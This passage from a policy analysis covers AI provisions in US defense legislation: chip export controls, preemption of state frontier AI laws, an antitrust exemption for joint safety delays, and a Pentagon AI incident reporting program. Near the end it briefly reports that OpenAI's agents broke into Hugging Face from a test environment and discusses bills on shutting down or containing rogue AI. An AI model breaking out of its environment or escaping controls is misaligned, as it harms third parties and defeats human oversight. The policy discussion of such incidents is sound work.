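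The bills are therefore in a weaker formal position than the GAIN AI Act was in 2025, when a full chamber had voted for a text containing it, but they are stronger politically. Mast sponsors one of the bills and chairs a committee whose consent the negotiators would normally seek, and House leaders have also lent support. On November 9 Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, said he strongly supported the chip provisions in the Senate version and would work to get them into the final act. Three days later, Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "a developing consensus in Congress" for limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

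Johnson endorsed the aim without naming a bill. He could keep his word by accepting the Chip Security Act alone, which would leave the president free to approve sales to China. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, has called new limits highly probable without promising them.

Trump had not endorsed any of the bills by mid-November. But Mast said that the White House had added provisions on overseas data centers to the AI OVERWATCH Act, and officials gave technical comments on the MATCH Act. In 2025, by contrast, the administration opposed the GAIN AI Act. This involvement does not prove that Trump supports the bills, because an administration also has reason to help write a bill that it expects to pass.

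### Nvidia's lobbying and the November controversy

Nvidia continued to lobby after its success in 2025. In July 2026 it said that the remote-access proposal could have "a material impact on our business". The Korea Times, citing The Information, reported that the company was among the strongest opponents of such limits in Washington. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reported in September that both companies were pressing the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, and that Warren had publicly challenged Nvidia's influence. Mills writes for a small AI news site, so the claim about AMD in particular needs better confirmation.

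Nvidia's influence then became a liability. On October 29 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Huang. The government already suspected Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, of helping China obtain restricted chips. Beijing denies the espionage claim, and Huang says he did not believe it. Huang resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board.

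Congress has not voted on the chip bills since, so the main evidence of the effect on votes is what members say. Owen Tedford, an analyst at the consultancy Beacon Research, saw a clear increase in momentum. But the Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved the three main bills months earlier, and senior senators had put them in the July package. The controversy probably mattered most to Republican leaders, who had dropped the GAIN AI Act when the White House objected and would now find it embarrassing to drop the chip bills for Nvidia.

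Huang's testimony in early December did little to help Nvidia. Mast accused him of "willful blindness" after a closed session on December 1, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), and lawmakers said Nvidia's general counsel contradicted him the next day. Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, said Huang had accepted that some chips reached China. Mast and John Moolenaar, the two most prominent Republican critics, already wanted tighter controls, so their reactions are weak evidence of what undecided members think.

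Nvidia has also softened its position. The Standard describes the company as open to government limits on exports to adversaries. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, submitted in writing to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, Huang (2026) said that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. This is close to the principle behind the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had opposed a year earlier. Huang also said the world's AI should run on American technology, a goal that favors selling more chips abroad.

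### Would the controls strengthen Chinese suppliers?

The industry's main argument is that a ban protects Huawei from competition. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia must buy from Huawei, which can use the revenue to improve its chips and eventually sell them elsewhere. Nvidia would lose money that pays for research. Software developers who had learned to work with Huawei's chips would have less reason to return to Nvidia's, even if Congress later lifted the ban.

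In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman fears that export controls on chips could hurt American industry as controls on satellites did. He voted for the 1998 defense act that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American components, and the American industry lost business. Congress did not let the president loosen the rules until the fiscal 2013 defense act, 14 years later. The former congressman also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year before.

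The figures fit his argument but don't prove it. Beijing has its own reasons to want Chinese chips and has encouraged companies to buy them, so Huawei would probably have grown without American controls. Permission to sell would probably not win the market back quickly either, since the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips and none had shipped. Nvidia's sales to Chinese data centers were near zero in August, so further restrictions would barely reduce its current research budget, though they would end its hope of returning to that market.

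Supporters of controls also answer that Huawei is held back by how many good chips it can make, not by a lack of customers. Existing controls keep China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines and limit its supply of fast memory. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, shutting out Nvidia helps it little. This argument does not work for satellites, which European companies could build without American parts. The argument also depends on allied governments continuing to restrict chipmaking equipment, which is why the MATCH Act matters to the whole package.

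The two sides also measure different things. A company cares about market share, and a sale to China takes a customer from Huawei, but the total computing power available to Chinese developers matters more for AI risk. Imported chips add to that total as long as Huawei sells all it can make. The 880,000 approved chips equal about nine months of Huawei's shipments at its early 2026 pace, and an H200 is probably more capable than most of the chips Huawei shipped.

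Whether to ban these exports depends partly on when the most dangerous AI systems will arrive. If they are two or three years away, delaying China now is worth a stronger Huawei later, but if they are fifteen years away, the industry's worry about losing the market deserves more weight. Nobody knows when they will arrive. The 18-month ban in the July version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would have handled that uncertainty better than the permanent ban now in circulation, because Congress would have had to review Huawei's output and Chinese models before renewing it.

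## Overriding state AI laws

Most AI proposals in the defense bill would add rules, but in November 2025 President Trump and House Republican leaders wanted to use the bill to override, or "preempt", state AI laws. They dropped that plan within about two weeks, and Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the effort has moved back to Congress. The leading proposal is a clause in the FRONTIER Act, whose main Democratic sponsor is now rewriting it.

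### The laws at stake

No federal statute requires AI developers to guard against catastrophic risks, but three states have passed laws that do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois had passed its own frontier bill, SB 315, by the time a large federal draft appeared in early June 2026.

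These laws have effects beyond their own states because a developer trains one model for the whole country. A safety plan that California requires therefore covers that model everywhere.

Many other state laws address different harms. Colorado's 2024 AI law dealt with discrimination by software that helps make decisions such as hiring, and California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The preemption proposals differ in how many of these laws they would override and whether they would impose federal duties on developers instead.

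### The ten-year moratorium

Republicans first tried to override state AI laws through the 2025 budget bill. The House passed it in May with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws aimed at AI. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, so Republicans did not need Democratic votes. But Senate rules let members challenge provisions that have little to do with the budget. Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chair, therefore replaced the ban with a provision that would withhold federal money from states that enforced AI laws.

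On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Marsha Blackburn, who offered the amendment, had tentatively agreed with Cruz on a five-year version two days earlier, then backed out. The margin overstates the opposition, because supporters of the ban, including Cruz, voted to remove it once they knew it would lose. Still, they could not hold a Republican majority for preemption while offering little in exchange.

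No state had yet enacted a frontier safety law. If the House version had become law, California, New York and Illinois could have passed such laws but not enforced them until 2035. Congress would have put no federal duties on developers in the meantime.

### The attempt in the fiscal 2026 defense bill

In September 2025, Cruz said the idea of overriding state AI laws was "not at all dead", according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). Alan Butler directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that has opposed each attempt. On November 18, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republicans were considering adding a ban on state AI regulation to the defense bill. The same day, Trump urged them to include it in the defense bill "or pass a separate Bill", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through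 AI Regulation Ban* (2025).

By then, the House and Senate had passed their versions of the bill, in September and October, and neither version included preemption. The leaders were therefore trying to add it during the final talks, but the negotiators left it out of the act.

No text of the proposal appears to have become public. People outside the talks could not tell whether it would override only state laws on AI developers or also those on chatbots, hiring and deepfakes, or how long it would last. Trump said a federal standard could protect children, but no detailed offer seems to have followed. The best guide to his terms is the executive order he signed in December, which told his advisers not to seek preemption of lawful state child safety protections.

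Republicans were divided. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) lists Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy among the opponents, who saw the proposal as federal overreach. Blackburn and Josh Hawley opposed it in the Senate. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas objected because their own states were regulating AI.

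Most Democrats opposed overriding state laws without strong federal rules to replace them. Public Citizen, a consumer group, made the same argument and called for federal protections that would serve as a minimum. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had fought the moratorium that summer. Her objection would normally have kept the section out, whatever Cruz wanted.

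By early December, Scalise was saying the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the language, according to a Politico report that Reason cites. Negotiators published their compromise without it on December 7. Adding preemption would have risked the Democratic votes the final bill needed and lost some Republican votes. The need for votes from both parties usually weakens new AI rules in the defense bill, but this time it protected existing state laws.

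### Executive Order 14365

A draft order against state AI laws had leaked in November, and the White House held it back after Republican lawmakers complained. On December 11, four days after the compromise defense text came out, Trump signed a version of it as Executive Order 14365. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains these instructions, among others:

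- The attorney general must form an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose access to part of a $42.5 billion broadband program, the money not needed to build networks.
- Federal agencies must consider withholding discretionary grants from states unless they agree not to enforce such laws.
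- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs.
- Trump's advisers must draft a preemption bill for Congress. It may not cover lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, or a state's own use of AI.

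Under the order, the Commerce Department could list SB 53 on the ground that forcing developers to report on catastrophic risks violates their right to free speech. California might then lose some broadband money, and the task force could sue. Developers would still have to follow SB 53 until a court blocked it, because only Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling can set aside a state law.

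The task force would also need a convincing legal argument. It could argue that a state law conflicts with federal regulations, but there are hardly any such regulations for AI developers. It could also argue that the law burdens interstate commerce. That became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in small pens, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork sold there. An argument that the law violates free speech may be stronger. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that required platforms to report on how they moderated certain content.

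The funding threat has limits too. Congress created the broadband program and set its terms, and the order applies the penalty only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Broadband Breakfast reported that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over it.

The administration carried out the order slowly. It formed the task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's list, the FTC statement and the Federal Communications Commission's proceeding had all stalled by May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On July 1 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as overridden to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President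 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The order did not stop New York's governor from signing the next frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, later in December 2025. Pressure from Washington may have had more effect in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI law, and Colorado replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. EPIC said the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were at most one cause of the change, because Colorado's governor and legislators had wanted to revise the law long before the suits were filed.

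A clearer case is Utah's HB 286, a frontier AI bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On February 12, the White House told the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the June primary. He plans to bring the bill back.

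### From the White House framework to section 9(b)

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative recommendations that the order required, in a four-page framework with no legal force. In it, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens" and opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI. According to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026), states would keep their general laws protecting children and consumers, their zoning powers and control of their own use of AI.

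Blackburn, who had led the removal of the moratorium, was by then sponsoring her own preemption bill, which included protections for children, copyright holders and conservative speech. Her change of position suggests that some Republican opponents objected mainly to getting too little in return for preemption.

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered a different exchange in their June draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years while requiring safety plans and outside audits from large developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the language could override all three frontier laws. Saxena reports that Trahan's office also named California's training data law and parts of the state's law on watermarking AI content as laws the draft could override.

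The freeze drew objections from both parties. Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In a June 16 letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the provision to challenge other state measures in court. The worry is plausible because a company accused of breaking a state rule on chatbots could claim that the rule really regulates how it trains its model.

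The sponsors narrowed the language in July. Section 9(b) of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate companies that use AI without developing it, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. Whistleblower protections like those in SB 53 would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas. Unlike the June freeze, the clause has no end date.

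The word "new" is ambiguous, so California could argue that SB 53, which is already in force, does not impose a new obligation. But the clause also forbids states to "enforce" covered laws, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. A court would probably give that summary some weight, but the wording of the statute would count for more.

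The clause would also bar some state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and thieves copy its weights. The company would have no federal duty to report the theft because it is below the bill's threshold. A state could not require a report either, because Section 9(b) covers incident reports from any developer, whatever the size of its model.

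For the largest developers, though, the federal duties would in some ways be stricter than those in California's SB 53, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a yearly audit that SB 53 does not require. States would lose the power to write these rules, but their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue for the bill's civil penalties. If the US attorney general sued first, a state could not bring its own case over the same violations while that suit was pending.

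### A floor instead of a ceiling

On November 19, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress, Trahan released an outline that would replace the clause with "floor preemption". The federal act would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect the public more. The full text is not yet public. In July she had praised the bill for giving developers "a single, clear national standard".

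| Proposal | State laws it would override | Duration | Duties on developers instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | most laws aimed at AI | ten years | none |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | laws on how developers build models | three years | safety plans and audits, which would expire at the same time |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | risk disclosure, audits, incident reporting | no end date | safety plans, audits, incident reports |
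| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | only laws weaker than the federal act | not yet public | an expanded version of the FRONTIER Act's duties |

Under a floor, the federal 72-hour deadline would apply instead of California's weaker 15-day one. Other rules would be harder to compare. If a state made developers publish incident reports that the federal government kept confidential, the public would learn more, but so might attackers looking for the same weakness. Unless Trahan's final text explains who decides which rule is more protective, courts will have to settle it law by law.

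A floor would also let states close the gap for smaller developers by covering them. But companies would not have a single set of rules, because they would have to meet the federal standard and then check each state for stricter rules.

### Fifty rulebooks or the only binding rules

The best-known estimate of the benefits of preemption comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He attributed about $561 billion of that to extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

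The estimate is therefore mostly a forecast of economic growth, and it depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The federal government collects roughly 17 cents of each dollar of national output, so $561 billion in revenue implies about $3.3 trillion in extra output, a little under 1 percent of the total for the decade. Removing state laws would add that much output only if those laws were slowing AI adoption considerably. Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but these counts do not measure what the laws cost companies.

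The cost argument is most convincing for laws on how businesses use AI, because these can affect a small firm that sells software in many states. At a debate in December 2026, the association's president, Matt Schruers, pointed to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Reason argues that startups, unlike large companies, cannot afford the lawyers to handle such rules.

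Startups have much less to fear from the frontier laws that section 9(b) is meant to override. Few companies train models above 10^26 operations, and those that do can afford to file several similar reports. A better argument for national rules here is that a developer cannot train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state effectively sets the rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Supporters of preemption also worry that delay will make a national standard harder to pass, a point Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, made in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

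Opponents reply that the state laws are the only binding rules on catastrophic risk that American developers face. Overriding them without a replacement would leave only voluntary commitments, which a company can drop when a competitor pulls ahead. States have also acted when Congress has not, and federal legislators have borrowed from their laws. The FRONTIER Act's safety plans and incident reports closely resemble those in SB 53.

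The two sides are closer on catastrophic risk than their slogans suggest. Fiefia, who wrote Utah's frontier bill, said at the same debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Butler said that Congress should match the strongest state protections and that ordinary legal rules could then resolve direct conflicts. Both positions are compatible with sufficiently strong national rules for frontier developers. But Fiefia objected to freezing state laws for even three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". Congress could meet part of that objection by having the override expire whenever the federal duties do, as the June draft would have.

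### Prospects in the fiscal 2027 bill

Preemption does not appear to be part of the fiscal 2027 defense talks. MeriTalk does not list it among the technology provisions of the House bill, and the late AI additions that Lau and colleagues describe concern chip exports. Negotiators could still add it. In 2025, Republican leaders began pushing to include it less than three weeks before the compromise text came out.

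Republicans have a reason to try again this month because they lose control of both chambers in January. But they would need Democratic votes for the final bill, and Democrats have little reason to give up state laws now when they will soon write the bills. In 2027, federal minimum standards that states can exceed will probably have a better chance in committee than a ban on stricter state laws. Trump could veto a bill with such standards because his order calls for a national framework that forbids conflicting state laws.

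## Antitrust cover for AI safety cooperation, and reporting of AI incidents

AI developers describe federal antitrust law, like state laws, as an obstacle, because it may forbid rival companies to agree to hold back a dangerous model. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks tried to change that with amendment 6561 to the Senate's defense bill, but the Senate never voted on it. A program for reporting AI failures inside the Defense Department has advanced further and is in the House bill that negotiators are now considering.

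### Why a joint delay may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Competitors who agree to sell less usually break it, because buyers then have fewer choices and pay more. Courts generally condemn such deals without weighing the reasons for them. Two developers who agree to delay releasing new models are arguably making such a deal. Customers who sue successfully can recover three times their losses, and executives can go to prison for the worst violations.

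A safety motive may not protect cooperating competitors from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court replied that anyone who thinks competition itself is dangerous should take the argument to Congress.

A developer can lawfully delay a release on its own, but a rival may then release first and win its customers. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this pressure could cause a race to the bottom on safety. He argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from even clearly beneficial cooperation. An article in Just Security adds that the same fear keeps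 American companies from acting together against distillation, the training of a new model on an existing model's answers to copy its abilities.

Antitrust fears are better founded for agreed delays than for sharing information. Courts judge most exchanges of technical information case by case, and in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, but its answer does not stop a customer from suing, and a lawyer would struggle to argue that an agreed delay is harmless to competition.

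### What the amendment would allow

The full text is in the Congressional Record for July 13. Companies could cooperate only on a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", meaning the potential for AI to do one of six things:

- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure, or cause operators to lose control of it, with serious effects
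- substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down the AI
- improve AI capabilities autonomously in a way that creates a reasonable risk of any of these harms
- fall into the hands of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or be developed by them, in a way that significantly threatens national security
- be open to unauthorized access, including theft of model weights and distillation, that either benefits one of those countries or creates a substantial risk of the other harms

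The amendment has two antitrust exemptions for these risks. One lets companies exchange information or assistance in good faith. Assistance includes hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend another computing power for a safety test. A company that receives assistance must use it for security and keep internal controls against other uses. The exemption does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanges of price information.

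The other exemption covers companies that coordinate to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI. Before acting, they must send the Attorney General written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need approval, and the text sets no waiting period.

Both exemptions are affirmative defenses, which a company raises after being sued. The company must then prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. The definition allows other purposes only if they account for no more than an "insubstantial part" of what the companies exchanged.

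The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction after determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". That determination would also end the companies' exemption, so a company could follow every step and still lose its protection because the Attorney General disagreed with it.

### The free-standing bill behind it

The injunction clause applies to companies "described in section 3", but the amendment has no section 3. Schiff and Banks probably copied the clause from a draft of a separate bill they introduced ten days later, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), in which section 3 is the antitrust exemption. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, had filed an almost identical text for the House defense bill on June 18, in which the reference to section 3 is correct (House Rules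 Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026)). It is unclear whether the Rules Committee allowed a vote on Latta's amendment.

The three versions differ in ways that would matter in court.

| | Latta, June 18 | Amendment 6561, July 13 | Free-standing bill, July 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a delay goes to | Attorney General and FTC | Attorney General | head of the Justice Department's antitrust division |
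| Conduct the delay exemption covers | exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies | the same | coordinating or "enter[ing] into agreements" |
| Companies lose protection from an injunction if | either agency determines bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive acts | the Attorney General determines this | they cannot prove their case, or the Attorney General shows that their conduct would probably raise overall risk |

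The wording on agreements fixes a weakness in the amendment, which would let a customer argue that Congress had exempted only the talks that led to a delay and not the promise to delay. The change to the injunction clause moves the decision from the Attorney General to a judge.

But the free-standing bill gives the government a new argument because its list of risks includes dangerous AI developed by China. An Attorney General could claim that a pause by American companies would increase the overall risk by letting Chinese companies catch up. An administration that sees AI as a race could make that claim about almost any pause.

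The sponsors present the bill mainly as a defense against foreign copying. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, includes statements by Schiff and Banks about theft by China and mentions delaying models in one line of a list. The bill's unusually varied supporters include Google, Encode, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme AI risks, and the conservative America First Policy Institute. Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and Ted Lieu, who have disagreed over other AI legislation, all cosponsored the House version. Encode's Sunny Gandhi said that companies able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent".

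Schiff's office says the bill tracks the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. The comparison holds for information sharing, but the 2015 law does not let companies jointly hold back a product. According to MeriTalk, negotiators left even the renewal of the 2015 exemption out of the fiscal 2026 defense bill agreement, weeks before the exemption was due to expire.

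The free-standing bill went to the Senate and House Judiciary Committees as S. 5105 (PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026)) and H.R. 9914 (PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026)). In late July, AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) listed no action after its introduction. Both bills lapse on January 3, 2027.

### Two laboratories postpone a release

Suppose two laboratories find in the same month that their unreleased models can plan attacks on water systems without expert help. Each needs three months to build safeguards, and neither wants to wait while the other sells. If Congress had enacted the amendment, they could proceed as follows:

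1. They compare test results under the information exemption, without discussing prices or costs.
2. They write to the Attorney General, naming the risk, the two models and the three months.
3. They hold back the models. Other developers remain free to release theirs.
4. If a customer sues, the laboratories must prove their good faith and their exclusive purpose.

Suppose the customer is a software company that spent an extra $2 million because the new models came out late. It could claim $6 million. During the lawsuit, its lawyers find an email in which an executive at one laboratory welcomes the delay because the older model is still selling well. The defense fails if the judge decides that this motive was more than insubstantial.

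Few business decisions have only one motive, so cautious lawyers might still advise against the delay. Notice and a good written record of the safety tests would improve the laboratories' chances, but the laboratories would not know the outcome until after the delay. Advance government approval would give them more certainty, but it would take longer, and the Justice Department would need people who could judge the technical claim.

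### The worry about cartels

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competing developers could coordinate on safety. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies asked whether the waiver would strengthen the industry's largest companies.

During a joint delay, the leading developers could go on charging for their older models without fear of one another's undercutting. The amendment sets no maximum length for a delay and does not require anyone with technical knowledge to check that the risk is real. It also keeps the notice secret, so customers might never learn that the developers had agreed to wait.

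Another problem is that the exemption for delays is not limited to the companies' own models. Read literally, it could cover an agreement between two developers and a cloud company not to host a smaller rival's model because they considered it dangerous. That may sometimes be the right decision, but a cartel would exclude a competitor in the same way. The bill summary in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists boycotts among the conduct that stays illegal, but the amendment and the bill state that rule only for exchanges of information.

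The safeguards are stronger against an open cartel than against companies that cooperate partly for safety and partly to limit competition. Companies planning a cartel would have to describe their plan to the Attorney General before they started, and if anyone sued, they would bear the burden of proof, which normally falls on the plaintiff. Customers keep the right to sue over anything outside the exemption. Congress could address much of the remaining concern by capping the length of a delay, limiting the exemption to the parties' own models and publishing the notice to the Attorney General once the delay ends.

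### The calls to slow down

Amodei requested a waiver during a wider campaign. On September 12 he published an essay urging slower AI development, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Two days later Trump dismissed the calls and described the claim that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax". Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

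Schiff and Banks filed their amendment two months before the essay, so they did not write it in response. Anthropic was not offering Congress an alternative either. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the ideas in the essay were so new that the company was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language (Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the Attorney General shared Trump's view, an exemption would also do little for companies that wanted to slow down, especially in the version that lets the Attorney General withdraw it.

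On July 14, the day after Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks filed the amendment, the Senate failed to take up the defense bill, so no one could offer the amendment for a vote. Banks's office named chip bills planned for the manager's amendment, but not the antitrust text. Negotiators could still add the exemption to the final act, but they would normally need the consent of the Judiciary Committees' leaders.

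### The House program for reporting AI incidents

In the May subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's bill, section 1501 would order the Secretary of Defense to set up a single program for reporting, analyzing and fixing AI failures across the department. The full committee approved the bill 44 to 12 on June 4 (MeriTalk). The program would have no end date because section 1501 would amend Title 10.

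An incident would count if an AI system:

- caused unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operated outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits
- materially performed worse in real or realistic conditions
- behaved in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm

The last item covers near misses. The department would still record an incident if software wrongly marked a hospital as a military target and an analyst caught the error. The program also covers vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that could affect a mission, compromise a system or lead to unauthorized behavior, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The Senate's repository of failures and near misses is part of its rules for autonomous weapons, while the House program would include AI used in logistics or office work.

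Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could report through a protected process. The Secretary would have to require "prompt" reporting, but the section does not set a deadline or identify who must report. The law firm Wiley Rein points out this gap in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). It also considers the protection thin, because the section would bar only punishment "on the basis of that report alone". A contracting officer who already had another complaint about a supplier could cite that complaint instead.

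An official chosen by the Secretary would receive the reports and decide whether each problem needs a local, program-level or department-wide response. For a department-wide problem, the department must write a corrective plan and confirm that it has carried out any fixes in the plan before it continues using the system. A program-level problem requires only whatever response the Secretary considers appropriate. Officials who wanted to keep using a system would therefore have a reason to classify its problem as program-level.

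Few people outside the department would see the results. From 2027 through 2031, the defense committees would receive an annual report giving the number of incident reports, the main trends and any recommendations. It would be unclassified, with a classified annex if needed. The section does not require the department to publish the annual report or to send incident reports to the Commerce Department's testing center, although a flaw in a commercial model could also affect civilian users. The department would share lessons "as appropriate".

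Wiley Rein warns that contractors may hesitate to show the department unfinished models if doing so exposes them to broad reporting of flaws. This is plausible, especially for early prototypes, where flaws are normal. The committee could reduce the problem by applying a lighter rule until the department uses a system in operations. The same draft has a framework for deploying AI models quickly, and a program that finds recurring failures would be more useful if its findings informed deployment decisions.

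### Reports from private developers

Advocates of incident reporting by private developers want to require the companies that build the most capable models to tell the government when something goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act would do this. As Saxena describes the bill, companies that only use AI tools built by others would have the lightest requirements. The House defense program instead depends on where the department uses AI, regardless of who built it or how powerful it is.

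A duty on developers to report incidents to the government would have covered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, whether or not the military was a customer. Under section 1501, OpenAI would probably have had nothing to report, because its agents started the break-in from the company's own test environment, which was not a Defense Department system. If the department had been using the same model, an OpenAI employee on a defense contract could have reported its behavior as a vulnerability, but it is doubtful that anyone would have had to. Cimino, speaking for Anthropic, has said that common federal standards make sense for incident reporting, so the largest developers may not all resist a reporting duty.

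### Whether the summer's incidents changed the talks

There is no public evidence that the Hugging Face break-in shaped the defense bill. The House committee had written its reporting program in May, and the House passed the bill on July 22, as the break-in was becoming public. Lawmakers responded mostly with separate bills. On July 23 Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to keep a way to suspend it or shut it down. In September Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the break-in when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents. WLRN's account of these bills does not mention the defense act.

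Chip exports were the AI subject that gained ground in the defense talks in the autumn, and the controversy over Nvidia is a more likely cause. In late November, Defense Daily reported on a dispute over the military's right to repair its own equipment. The negotiators could have strengthened the reporting program without announcing it. A modest change would be to require contractors to report when a model they supply to the department escapes its controls anywhere, including in their own laboratories.

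## The case for and against legislating on AI through the defense bill

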